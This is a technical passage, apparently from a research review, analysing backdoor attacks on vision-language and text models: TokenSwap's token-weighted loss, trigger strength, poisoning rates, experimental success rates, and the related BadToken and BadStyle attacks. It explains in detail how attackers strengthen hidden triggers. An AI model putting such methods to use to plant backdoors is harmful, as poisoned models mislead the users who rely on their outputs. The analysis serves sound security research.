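Clean data can also undo a backdoor. In the toy model, further training on clean examples alone keeps lowering *b*, and with it the chance of a swap on patched pictures, but only very slowly, because the push is weak once swaps on clean pictures are rare. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued with clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the ASR was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had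 seen. The attack worked best when they spread the poisoned examples evenly through training. In a real network, clean and triggered inputs share far more than the single number *b*, so clean training can probably disturb the backdoor in other ways too.

### How strong the trigger must be

The toy model suggests that a weak trigger is much harder to learn. Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, formally analysed a very small transformer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much each input token contributes to the output. The transformer sorts sequences into two classes. Some tokens in each sequence carry the true signal, and the rest are noise. The attacker replaces some of the noise tokens with trigger tokens of a chosen strength and flips the label.

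The attack provably succeeds if the trigger is strong enough for the share of poisoned examples, and that share isn't so large that the trigger dominates. Success means that the model classifies new clean sequences correctly and triggered ones wrongly, with high probability. In one combination that meets these conditions, the trigger's strength grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the poisoned share shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the length. A stronger trigger can thus make up for fewer poisoned examples.

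Three runs on synthetic data show the different outcomes:

| Trigger strength | Share poisoned | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 69.1% | 0% |

The attacker wants high accuracy in the third column and low accuracy in the fourth. A trigger of strength 1 did not affect the test results, and too many poisoned examples made the model perform worse on clean inputs.

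In this theory, "strength" means the strength of the trigger in the input. The poisoned answer is always the opposite label, the largest change possible with two classes. The theory therefore supports what the toy model implies about faint triggers, but it doesn't cover an answer that changes by two words out of twelve. For TokenSwap, the earlier comparison of triggers suggests that the default patch was already strong enough.

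### Does a nearby target make the backdoor easier?

Zhang and colleagues also present a theorem that swaps are easier to induce than fixed targets that don't match the picture. The theorem relies on the geometric model described earlier, and it seems to conflict with their description of the swap as hard to learn.

The proof measures difficulty as the squared distance between the adapter's output for a picture, $f_\theta(v)$, and the vector of the target caption, $t$. The gradient of that distance is

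$$2\,\bigl(f_\theta(v)-t\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial f_\theta(v)}{\partial\theta},$$

which is why a closer target also gives a weaker push. In the simplest case, each training step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. A near target and a far one then take equally many steps to get 90 per cent of the way.

The bigger omission is that the proof only requires poisoned pictures to move towards a new caption, while a backdoor also requires their clean counterparts to stay with the old one. Suppose the two caption vectors are a distance *d* apart. A model that ignores the trigger patch can place both pictures halfway between them, at a squared distance of $d^2/4$ from each target. Learning to react to the patch could therefore reduce the squared distance by at most $d^2/4$ for each picture. Zhang and colleagues assume that *d* is tiny for a swap and large for an unrelated target, so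 under the theorem's own assumptions, learning the trigger helps least for a swap. This doesn't prove that swaps are harder to learn, because the real models learn by predicting tokens, and the loss for confusing "dog" with "cat" doesn't depend on how close the caption vectors are.

*BadToken* includes a rough test of whether a backdoor works better when the replacement word is similar to the original. Yuan and colleagues kept "dog" as the original word and tried six replacements, with similarity ranging from 0.76 for "cat" to 0.12 for "desk". The ASR was between 97 and 99 per cent for all six, with no trend. Because every result was near the maximum, the test could have missed a small advantage for similar words, and it measured only final success, not learning speed. The results don't suggest that a dissimilar target word is a serious obstacle when the replacement is always the same.

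The control with black pictures, on which LLaVA-1.5 never learned to swap, doesn't settle the issue either. Even without the doubtful comparison figure, the result of zero is puzzling, because the instruction named the subject, the verb and the object, and the patch indicated whether to swap them, so the model had everything the rule requires. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trigger alone can't override the language model's habits. That fits the second cause, because an instruction that lists the words in their usual order makes the usual sentence very probable. But the model may also have failed to detect the patch on such an unusual picture. Training it to write a fixed sentence on the same black images would distinguish the two explanations.

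## How the token-weighted loss works

An attacker who runs the training can counter these obstacles by changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive token-weighted (ATW) loss, which puts extra weight on the changed tokens, especially those to which the model still assigns a low probability. They adapted it from focal loss, which a team at Facebook invented in 2017 for computer vision.

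### Focal loss

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) addresses a problem in training a network to find all the objects in a photograph in a single pass. Such a detector checks up to about 100,000 candidate regions per photograph, with perhaps a thousand background regions for every one that contains an object. The detector soon classifies most of the background correctly and with confidence, so each of these regions adds very little to the loss. But there are so many of them that their combined loss outweighs the loss from the few regions that matter.

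The ordinary loss for a region is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Focal loss multiplies this by a factor that shrinks as *p* grows:

$$\text{FL}(p)=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

The number γ sets how sharply the factor shrinks as *p* rises. At γ = 0, the factor is always 1, so the loss is the ordinary loss. At γ = 2, the loss on a region with *p* = 0.9 is a hundredth of its ordinary value, while the loss on a region with *p* at or below 0.5 is at least a quarter of its ordinary value.

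The team also tried the simpler method of giving regions with objects a fixed extra weight, however well the model already predicted them. The best fixed weight raised average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, from 30.2 to 31.1. Focal loss with γ = 2 raised it to 34.0, and γ = 5 gave 32.2, so a higher γ isn't always better. The exact formula mattered little, since a different one that also shrank the loss on easy regions scored almost the same.

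A poisoned caption has a similar but much milder imbalance, with a few tokens that the model predicts badly among others that it predicts well. Two changed tokens in twelve is a much larger share than one region in a thousand, so the success of focal loss in object detection is only weak evidence that short captions need a similar loss.

### The weight on the changed tokens

The ATW loss starts from a token mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which tokens of a poisoned answer the attacker changed. If each word is one token, the mask for "a cat chases a dog" is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The attacker made the swap and therefore knows where the ones belong. For token *j* with mask value $m_j$, the weight is

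$$w_j=\begin{cases}1+\alpha(1-p_j)^{\gamma} & \text{if } m_j=1,\\ 1 & \text{if } m_j=0,\end{cases}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after the picture, the instruction and the preceding tokens of the poisoned answer. The loss for an answer of *K* tokens is

$$\ell_{\text{ATW}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j\log p_j.$$

The number α sets the size of the extra weight, and γ sets how quickly the extra fades as the model learns the token. Focal loss can only shrink a term, but this weight never falls below 1. Multiplying out the formula shows how the two are related:

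$$\ell_{\text{ATW}}=\underbrace{-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\log p_j}_{\text{ordinary loss}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j:\,m_j=1}\text{FL}(p_j)}_{\text{focal loss on changed tokens}}.$$

So the attacker keeps the whole ordinary loss and adds α times the focal loss on the changed tokens.

Zhang and colleagues require α and γ to be positive but don't state which values they used for their main results. The table uses α = 4 and γ = 2, chosen only for illustration.

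| Probability of a changed token | Weight | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.84 | 3.91 | 18.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the invented 12-token caption from the previous section, the two changed tokens each had a probability of 0.02 and together contributed 7.82 to the loss, before dividing by the length. The weight raises their contribution to 37.88. The other ten tokens still contribute 5.11, so the changed tokens' share of the loss rises from 60 to 88 per cent. In the 200-token answer, their share rises from 7 to 27 per cent.

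The unweighted loss reached these same shares once the model had learned the style of the captions and gave the unchanged tokens a probability of 0.9. In a short caption, then, the weight mostly speeds up a concentration that would have happened anyway. It still has some effect later, raising the shares to 97 and 64 per cent when the unchanged tokens are at 0.9.

The adaptive weight also favours the first misplaced noun, which decides whether the model swaps the two nouns at all. Teacher forcing makes the second noun easier to predict, so it gets a smaller weight. If the first has a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.3, their weights are 4.84 and 2.96. The first noun then accounts for 84 per cent of the two nouns' combined loss, compared with 76 per cent under the ordinary loss. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this advantage, since they treat the swapped tokens as a group.

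The ATW loss divides by the answer's full length, *K*, which stops long answers from dominating the training but makes a changed token count for less in a longer answer. Lin and colleagues avoided this dilution by dividing the loss for a picture by the number of regions matched to objects, without counting background regions. With the ATW loss, α would have to be close to 100 for the changed tokens to supply 88 per cent of the loss in the 200-token answer. The published experiments used one-sentence captions, so they don't show whether such an extreme weight would work.

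The clean counterparts and the other clean examples keep the ordinary loss, to preserve the model's utility. The total is simply

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATW}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the sum of the ordinary losses on all clean examples and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATW}}$ the sum of the weighted losses on the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the formula needs no further factor to balance the two, because they apply to separate data and because α and γ already control the strength of the second. The data are separate, but both losses adjust the same parameters. A larger α therefore also makes each poisoned caption pull harder against its clean counterpart.

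### How hard the loss pushes

The share of the loss is only a rough guide to the push on the scores. Let *z* be the score of the correct token, which the ordinary loss pushes up with a strength of 1 − *p*. The simplest way to include the weight is to compute it at each step and then treat it as a fixed number. The push becomes

$$(1-p)\,\bigl[1+\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr].$$

But the weight itself depends on *p*, and the training software may take that into account. The loss on a changed token is then a function of *p* in two places, and the product rule gives

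$$\frac{d\ell}{dp}=-\frac{1+\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma}}{p}+\alpha\gamma(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

A small increase in *z* raises *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying by this and reversing the sign gives the push on the score:

$$(1-p)\,\bigl[1+\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr]+\alpha\gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

The first part is the push from before. The second part is there because a higher *p* also lowers the weight, which lowers the loss a little more. With α = 4 and γ = 2, the three versions compare as follows:

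| Probability | Ordinary loss | Weight treated as fixed | Weight treated as a function of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.74 | 5.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 3.82 | 5.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 2.07 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version they used. It was probably the one in the last column, because common training software differentiates through the weight unless the programmer prevents it. Lin and colleagues also did this when they derived the gradient of focal loss. The two versions differ by only about 13 per cent at the start, but by nearly 70 per cent at probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5. In that range the misplaced noun may be about to become more probable than the ordinary one, so anyone who tried to reproduce the results with a version that doesn't differentiate through the weight might get a weaker backdoor.

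*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) gives a compact way to write the same result. The gradient of focal loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss times

$$g(p,\gamma)=(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

The ATW loss therefore multiplies the ordinary push on a changed token by 1 + α*g*. This multiplier can exceed the weight's maximum of 1 + α, which is 5 in the example, because at γ = 2, *g* is greater than 1 for most probabilities below about 0.3. The multiplier is 5.46 at a probability of 0.02 and peaks at about 5.9 near 0.1.

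Both parts of the push have the same sign, so differentiating through the weight can't reverse the direction of training. This isn't true of every adaptive weight. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) examines an inverse focal loss, whose factor $(1+p)^{\gamma}$ grows with the model's confidence. When γ is above 4, the loss's gradient can have the wrong sign for some values of *p*, so training would make the correct answer less probable.

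In the 12-token caption, the weight raises the changed tokens' share of the total push from 33 per cent to between 70 and 73 per cent, depending on the version. In the 200-token answer, it raises their share from 2 per cent to 11 or 12 per cent. This is a larger proportional increase, but most of the push in the long answer still goes to words unrelated to the backdoor.

### Simpler choices

An attacker who wanted more emphasis on the swap could use a simpler loss than ATW, with a constant extra weight on the changed tokens. The formula gives this loss at γ = 0. Researchers on grammar correction have used such weights for years. *Approaching Neural Grammatical Error Correction as a Low-Resource Machine Translation Task* (2018) multiplies the loss on every corrected word by a constant. Added to the researchers' earlier changes, this gave their system its best score up to that stage on a standard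 test. *CUNI System for the Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* (2019) explains that the weight is useful because most words in a learner's sentence are already right, so a model can do fairly well by copying its input unchanged, and training may get stuck there. Similarly, a captioning model can do fairly well by ignoring the trigger and writing the ordinary caption, and its training may get stuck in the same way.

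A constant weight does not shrink as the model learns a token. With a weight of 5, a changed token that already has a probability of 0.9 still gets a push of 0.5, about five times the push from the adaptive weight. The constant weight also does not change the balance between the two nouns. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack generally worked better with γ above zero.

Another option is focal loss on every token, which needs no mask. Its weakness is that the model is also uncertain about many harmless words. Suppose that eight of the ten unchanged tokens in the caption have a probability of 0.9, but the other two are adjectives, such as "brown", with a probability of 0.05. The changed tokens are still at 0.02. Their share of the loss is then:

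| Loss | Changed tokens' share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 53% |
| Focal loss on every token, γ = 2 | 58% |
| ATW loss, α = 4, γ = 2 | 85% |

Focal loss removes nearly all of the contribution from the eight easy tokens but keeps the contribution from the adjectives. The model will probably continue to assign the adjectives low probability, because the caption's writer could just as well have chosen "small" or left the adjective out. In this example, the mask does far more than the adaptive factor to direct training towards the swap.

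The third choice is to repeat the poisoned examples. Five copies of a caption multiply the push on all twelve tokens by five, so the changed tokens still supply 60 per cent of the caption's loss and a third of its push. But between "cat" and "dog", the five copies have the same effect as a constant weight of 5, because there are now five poisoned copies for the single clean counterpart. The model also trains five times as much on the rest of the caption, and may memorise it. However, an attacker can repeat examples without any control over the loss.

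### When the weight is too large

Too much weight can make the model swap the roles in clean pictures too. Under the ordinary loss, a model that ignores the patch does best by giving "dog" and "cat" a probability of 50 per cent each. A constant weight of 5 on the poisoned caption raises the best probability for "cat" to about 83 per cent. The adaptive weight, with α = 4 and γ = 2, raises it to between 61 and 68 per cent, depending on how the software treats the gradient. With either weight, "cat" becomes more probable than "dog", so such a model would swap the roles in every picture of this kind, patched or clean, if it always picked the most probable word.

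A model that does react to the patch can escape this compromise, but the weight affects how training proceeds. In the toy model from the previous section, the probability of a swap on clean pictures peaked at about 17 per cent before falling again. If the poisoned examples have a constant weight of 5, the model reaches a swap probability of one half on patched pictures in about a fifth of the time it took without the weight, but the peak on clean pictures rises to 29 per cent. The adaptive weight cuts the time to less than a third, with a peak of only about 20 per cent, because it has largely faded by the time the clean counterparts need to bring the swap probability on clean pictures back down. A real model has many more ways to separate the two cases, so the figures only illustrate why a fading weight might be safer for the attacker.

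Over-weighting also hurt performance in experiments on two tasks that did not involve backdoors. When Lin and colleagues put 99.9 per cent of the class weight on regions with objects, average precision fell to 25.1, compared with 30.2 with equal weights. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) trains a language model to edit text, with a separate loss term for finding the place to edit. Too much weight on that term harmed ordinary language modelling and too little weakened the edits, and the researchers settled on a weight of 0.01.

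In their main tests of TokenSwap with the weighted loss, Zhang and colleagues found no swaps on clean pictures. Most of these tests seem to have used 128 pictures, however, so the true rate could still be about 2 per cent. Every main comparison also used the same training data, with a clean counterpart for each poisoned caption, so the tests don't show how heavily the loss could be weighted with fewer counterparts before swaps appeared on clean pictures.

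Badly formed captions pose a different risk. A robust loss reduces the influence of outliers, and Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite. The ATW loss does the same as focal loss on the changed tokens. A literal swap such as "two ball chase a dogs" stays improbable for longer than "a cat chases a dog", so it keeps a high weight for longer. The loss may therefore put much of its extra weight on the swaps that a human reader would notice most easily.

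### Who can use the loss

The ATW loss requires training code that distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones, reads a mask for each poisoned answer, and computes a different loss for the marked tokens. A malicious provider can write this code, but a data poisoner controls only the dataset, and the victim's ordinary training code would ignore any masks added to it.

Zhang and colleagues also test a setting they call restricted access, in which the attacker doesn't have the victim's training data. They simulate this by training on one collection of photographs and testing on another. But the attacker still runs the training and chooses the loss, so the results don't apply to an attacker who can only poison data.

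The loss leaves no separate component in the finished model, so a customer who receives only the trained parameters can't read from them which loss was used or whether there was a mask. Access to the training code gives the customer a better chance, since the code must treat the marked tokens differently.

An attacker who can't change the loss can't use this method, but could still cause the swap by poisoning the data. Models trained on the same kind of poisoned data with the ordinary loss still swapped the roles in many captions. Their success rates are probably close to the best that an attacker could achieve by poisoning data alone, because the researchers controlled the whole training set and poisoned a large part of it.

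## What the experiments show

The main TokenSwap experiments compare the weighted loss with the ordinary one on the same poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues attacked BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 2025. They trained each model on one photograph collection at a time, either Flickr8k (8,000 pictures), Flickr30k (about 32,000) or MSCOCO (more than 120,000), and tested it on triggered pictures from the same collection.

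The version called "BadNet" is TokenSwap trained with the ordinary loss instead of the ATW loss. The name is a little misleading, because it usually refers to a 2017 attack on classifiers. Both versions here use the same swapped captions and noise patch. The loss is the only intended difference, so any gap in ASR should come from the loss or from chance.

A model rarely words its caption exactly as a person did, so a program can't count swaps by looking for two exchanged nouns. The researchers instead gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the picture, the human-written caption and the backdoored model's caption, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the subject and object had traded roles. People also inspected the results, and on MSCOCO they agreed with GPT-4o-mini 97.3 per cent of the time. The instructions called the second caption "adversarially modified", which might encourage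 a yes, but GPT-4o-mini found almost no swaps on clean pictures. It also judged both versions of the attack, so its mistakes should largely cancel out in the comparison.

The table lists 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, leaving out Qwen2.5-VL on Flickr30k. The rows run from lowest to highest ASR with the ordinary loss.

| Model | Collection | ASR, ordinary loss | ASR, weighted loss | Gain in points |
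|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | MSCOCO | 39.06% | 75.00% | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MSCOCO | 42.86% | 60.00% | 17.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Flickr30k | 46.09% | 81.25% | 35.2 |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr30k | 53.13% | 80.47% | 27.3 |
| InstructBLIP | MSCOCO | 57.81% | 57.81% | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | MSCOCO | 64.84% | 77.34% | 12.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MSCOCO | 67.97% | 74.22% | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Flickr30k | 75.00% | 80.47% | 5.5 |
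| Qwen2.5-VL | Flickr8k | 76.60% | 85.87% | 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Flickr30k | 78.91% | 85.16% | 6.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Flickr8k | 79.69% | 89.06% | 9.4 |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr8k | 81.25% | 91.41% | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Flickr8k | 83.59% | 89.06% | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Flickr8k | 85.94% | 85.16% | −0.8 |

The weighted loss did better in 12 of these comparisons. The mean gain was about 13 points and the median was 9. The mean was higher because three gains of 27 to 36 points made up more than half of the total. Large gains occurred only where the ordinary loss had done badly. Where the ordinary loss already reached 60 per cent, the weighting never added more than 12.5 points.

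Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since an ASR of 86 per cent leaves only 14 points to gain. But the weighted loss still helped BLIP-2 more when measured by the share of failed swaps it removed, which accounts for how much room each model had to improve. It removed between 54 and 59 per cent of them with BLIP-2 on each of the three collections, and between 20 and 33 per cent with the smaller LLaVA model.

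One possible reason is that the researchers trained fewer parts of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP than of LLaVA. With fewer trainable parameters, these models may have learned the swap less well from ordinary training, so the weight could improve the result more. InstructBLIP on MSCOCO doesn't fit this explanation, because the weight added nothing even though the baseline was weak and only the adapter was trainable.

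The choice of photographs mattered at least as much as the loss. With the ordinary loss, the five models averaged 81 per cent on Flickr8k and 55 per cent on MSCOCO. The weighted loss raised these averages to 88 and 69 per cent.

### How precise the figures are

Every score in the table except Qwen's matches a multiple of 1/128, which fits a test on 128 pictures, as do the earlier results for different triggers. If the test had used 256 pictures, about half of the scores would have fallen between those multiples. With 128 pictures, each one is worth 0.78 percentage points, and a backdoor that truly works 80 per cent of the time would score between about 73 and 87 per cent in most tests.

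The uncertainty is larger for a difference between two scores. If we treat the two tests as independent, the smaller LLaVA model's gain of 6.3 points on Flickr30k has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 16 points, so it could easily be chance. BLIP-2's gain of 27.3 points, also on Flickr30k, has an interval from 16 to 38. By this standard, six of the 12 gains that don't involve Qwen are too large to be easily explained by chance: all three for BLIP-2, two for InstructBLIP, and one for the larger LLaVA model.

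The other six comparisons are still somewhat informative when pooled. The average gain across the six LLaVA tests is 5.9 points, with an interval of about 2 to 10. The weight probably helps modestly on LLaVA, but we can't tell from the published figures on which collection.

These intervals may be too wide, because the researchers probably tested both versions on the same pictures. In that case, the strength of the evidence depends on how often the two models disagreed. A gain of 6.3 points is eight pictures. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the weighted loss gained eight pictures and lost none, but quite a good one if it gained 20 and lost 12. The paper gives only the totals, so readers can't tell how often the models disagreed.

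Qwen's scores don't fit a test on 128 pictures. Its two MSCOCO scores, 42.86 and 60.00 per cent, would fit a test on 35 or 70. The 17-point gain would be slightly larger than chance would readily produce with 70 pictures, but chance could easily produce it with 35. An earlier version of the paper covered only the other four models, so the researchers may have assembled Qwen's tests separately.

Small test sets are common in this field. Yuan and colleagues tested their word-substitution attack, which replaced "dog" with "cat", on 100 hand-checked pictures from each collection. That was enough for their purpose, since a backdoor that works half the time couldn't plausibly reach an ASR of 98 per cent on 100 pictures, but it would be too few to distinguish two losses whose ASRs differ by six points.

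Besides sampling error, the results are uncertain because training involves chance, for example in which captions the attacker poisons and the order in which the model sees the examples. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating the whole training several times, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

The tests of the trigger patch give a rough estimate of how much the ASR varies by chance. The researchers trained BLIP-2 on Flickr8k with patches of four sizes, and with patches in the middle of the picture, in the top left corner or in all four corners. The ASR ranged from 87.5 to 92.2 per cent. If size and position make little real difference, this spread of nearly five points is about what we should expect from chance in training and testing combined. It is much smaller than BLIP-2's largest gains but almost as large as a typical gain on LLaVA.

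### Unfamiliar photographs and questions

The researchers also trained BLIP-2 and the smaller LLaVA model on MSCOCO and tested them on the two Flickr collections. The table also includes the MSCOCO results for comparison.

| Model trained on MSCOCO | Tested on | ASR, ordinary loss | ASR, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | MSCOCO | 39.06% | 75.00% |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr8k | 54.69% | 88.28% |
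| BLIP-2 | Flickr30k | 44.53% | 76.56% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | MSCOCO | 67.97% | 74.22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Flickr8k | 68.75% | 80.47% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Flickr30k | 63.28% | 74.22% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weighted loss generalises much better than the ordinary loss. They compare each transferred model with one trained on the collection used for testing, which shows how much an attacker without access to the victim's data loses by training on different photographs. On Flickr8k, BLIP-2 drops 27 points with the ordinary loss but only 3 with the weighted loss.

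With either loss, BLIP-2 did better on the unfamiliar Flickr pictures than on pictures from MSCOCO, the collection it had trained on, so the 27 points are not a failure to transfer in the usual sense. With the ordinary loss, it had learned the swap badly from MSCOCO, and the backdoor was still weak on Flickr. The weighted loss gave it an advantage of 36 points on MSCOCO, 34 on Flickr8k and 32 on Flickr30k, which looks like the same advantage carried from one collection to another rather than a separate improvement in generalisation.

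With the ordinary loss, BLIP-2's ASR on Flickr8k was 81 per cent after training on Flickr8k and 55 per cent after training on MSCOCO. Both tests used Flickr8k pictures, so something about the MSCOCO training data made the swap harder to learn. With the weighted loss, the two figures were 91 and 88 per cent. MSCOCO's captions may pair more kinds of subject and object, which would make the changed words more varied, but the style of the captions could matter too. The pattern was weaker for LLaVA, where the gap was 15 points with the ordinary loss and 9 with the weighted one.

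All of these tests used captioning. In question answering, the weighted loss raised the ASR from 79.89 to 84.83 per cent in one test and from 75.61 to 78.92 per cent in another. The backdoor evidently works beyond captioning, and it was already strong without the weighting. The gains are small, and ruling out chance by the standard used above would take a test of about 450 questions for the first and about 1,200 for the second.

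### Clean pictures and other errors

Neither loss did much visible damage to the models' ordinary captions. ROUGE-1, one of the measures used, is the word overlap between a model's caption and a human-written one, regardless of word order. Compared with an unpoisoned model, the ROUGE-1 score on clean pictures fell in seven of the 14 weighted-loss runs, by at most 1.7 points, and rose in the other seven.

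ROUGE-1 can't reveal a swap, though. The ASR on clean pictures measures swaps directly, and it was zero in every main run with the weighted loss. The ordinary loss produced a single swap, by BLIP-2 on MSCOCO. One test of 128 pictures can't rule out a true rate of about 2 per cent, but the twelve weighted-loss tests of that size together put the average rate below about 0.2 per cent.

The weighted loss appears to do worse in one transfer test. When BLIP-2 trained on MSCOCO and described clean Flickr30k pictures, it scored 26.1 with the weighted loss and 31.8 with the ordinary one on ROUGE-L, a related measure that takes word order into account. But the weighted model's reported score on triggered pictures was 31.0, and swaps should make that score lower than the clean one. The researchers may have put the clean and triggered scores in each other's columns.

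ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so a trigger that only swapped two nouns would leave a model's score unchanged. In 12 of the 14 weighted-loss runs, the scores with and without the trigger are within three points of each other, so the triggered captions mostly kept the right vocabulary. The exceptions are Qwen on MSCOCO, where the score fell from 43.9 to 38.0, and BLIP-2 on Flickr30k, where it fell from 39.0 to 32.6. With the ordinary loss, BLIP-2's score on Flickr30k fell by only about one point, so the 27-point gain in ASR from the weighted loss there seems to have come with changes beyond the noun swap.

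The opposite happened with InstructBLIP on MSCOCO, where the weight made no difference to the ASR. The trigger cut the ROUGE-1 score from 39.6 to 31.8 with the ordinary loss, but only from 41.6 to 41.3 with the weighted loss. The weighted version seems to have altered less of the caption outside the swaps.

Zhang and colleagues also report triggered captions that were wrong in ways other than a noun swap, although every poisoned caption in training was a noun swap. They interpret this as a sign that the backdoor corrupts the model's understanding of how objects relate, beyond teaching it a rule about two words. That is possible, but a model that had learned the rule imperfectly would also make assorted mistakes. A better test would use pictures whose captions the researchers had excluded from poisoning, such as a man sitting on a bench. If the trigger regularly produced captions like "a bench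 sitting on a man", the model would have learned something broader than swapping a subject and a direct object.

The judge counted captions as successful attacks only if the subject and object had swapped roles. A caption that misdescribed the scene in some other way would count as a failed attack, so the share of triggered captions that mislead a user could be higher than the ASR.

### What the extra weight was compared with

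The main experiments kept the data the same, so they isolate the effect of replacing the ordinary loss with the ATW loss. But that replacement simultaneously gives the changed tokens more weight than their neighbours, makes this extra weight fade as the model learns, and increases the overall influence of the poisoned examples relative to the clean ones.

The tests of α and γ separate the first two to some extent, because they include γ = 0, the constant extra weight. Zhang and colleagues found that values above zero generally worked better for both settings, and that each had a best range. But the constant-weight control is only one point in a chart, and "generally" implies some exceptions. The constant weight also may not have had a fair test, because it doesn't fade and so its best α is probably lower. A fair comparison would use each method's own best setting, preferably on all five models.

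The choice of settings could also have inflated the main gains. The ATW loss has two settings to tune, α and γ, that the ordinary loss lacks. If the researchers chose them by ASR on the test pictures, they would have partly selected for luck, which can add a few points on a test of 128 pictures. Choosing the settings on a separate set of pictures would remove this problem. The largest gains would almost certainly remain, but a gain of five or six points might not.

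No experiment separates the effect of weighting the changed words from the effect of weighting the poisoned examples as a whole. The obvious control would multiply the loss on every token of a poisoned caption by the same factor. If this raised the ASR as much as the ATW loss did, singling out the changed words would be unnecessary. The calculations in the previous section suggest that singling them out should help, at least in long answers, but whether it helps in one-sentence captions is unknown.

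Zhang and colleagues published the work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Peer reviewers don't normally rerun experiments, and no other team seems to have reproduced these. Repeating the BLIP-2 and LLaVA runs five times each, on a thousand test images, would be enough to settle most of the doubts about the smaller gains.

The two LLaVA models provide the only comparison of size within one family. With the ordinary loss, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 77 per cent over the three collections and the 13-billion-parameter version 75 per cent. With the weighted loss, the averages were 83 and 81 per cent. Doubling the size made no clear difference to the backdoor or to the effect of the weighting, but a doubling is far too small to predict how current frontier systems would behave.

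## Other ways to strengthen a weak training signal

The ATW loss raises the weight of the words the attacker changed. Other attackers have used a separate loss for the target text, added a loss term for the meaning of the whole answer, trained a second model as a teacher, or picked their poisoned examples more carefully. Most of these methods deal with only part of what makes the swap difficult, because the altered text is either short but always the same, or varied but replaces the whole answer.

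### A separate loss for the target text

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes BadStyle, an attack on text models by a malicious provider. The trigger is the style of the user's request, such as biblical, Shakespearean or legal. The backdoored model answers a request in that style as usual, then adds a fixed sentence that sends the reader to a website. The researchers argue that the rest of the answer dominates the ordinary loss because it can be long, while the added sentence is short.

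They therefore add two terms. Suppose the added sentence has *n* tokens, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th of them after the request, the normal answer and the earlier tokens of the sentence. For a request in the trigger style, the first term is

$$\ell_{\text{force}}=-\frac{\log p_1+\dots+\log p_n}{n},$$

which falls as the added sentence becomes more probable. For a clean request, the second term is

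$$\ell_{\text{sup}}=-\frac{\log(1-p_1)+\dots+\log(1-p_n)}{n},$$

which rises as the same sentence becomes more probable. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda_f$ times the average of the first term and $\lambda_s$ times the average of the second.

The first term amounts to a constant extra weight on the added sentence, like the ATW loss with γ = 0. However, it divides by the length of that sentence instead of the length of the whole answer, so a longer answer does not weaken it. Suppose the sentence has 10 tokens and the full answer has 200. In the ordinary loss, each token of the sentence has a weight of 1/200. With $\lambda_f=1$, the new term adds 1/10, so each token counts 21 times as much as before (leaving aside the factor that balances poisoned examples against clean ones).

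The second term partly duplicates the ordinary loss. At the end of a clean answer, the correct next token is normally an end-of-text marker, so the ordinary loss already lowers the score of every other token with a strength equal to that token's probability. The second term lowers the score of the added sentence's first token with the same strength, *p*, so it only adds weight to an existing effect there. It has a new effect on the sentence's later tokens, because no clean training answer contains the beginning of the sentence.

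Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, with a poisoning rate of 20 per cent. They tested each model on 200 other requests. The table gives the average ASR over six styles and the ASR for a much cruder trigger, the meaningless word "cf" at the start of the request.

| Model | "cf", ordinary loss | Six styles, ordinary loss | Six styles, with both terms |
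|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 99.5% | 78.1% | 95.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 98.5% | 13.9% | 85.2% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 71.4% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 95.0% | 77.7% | 90.4% |

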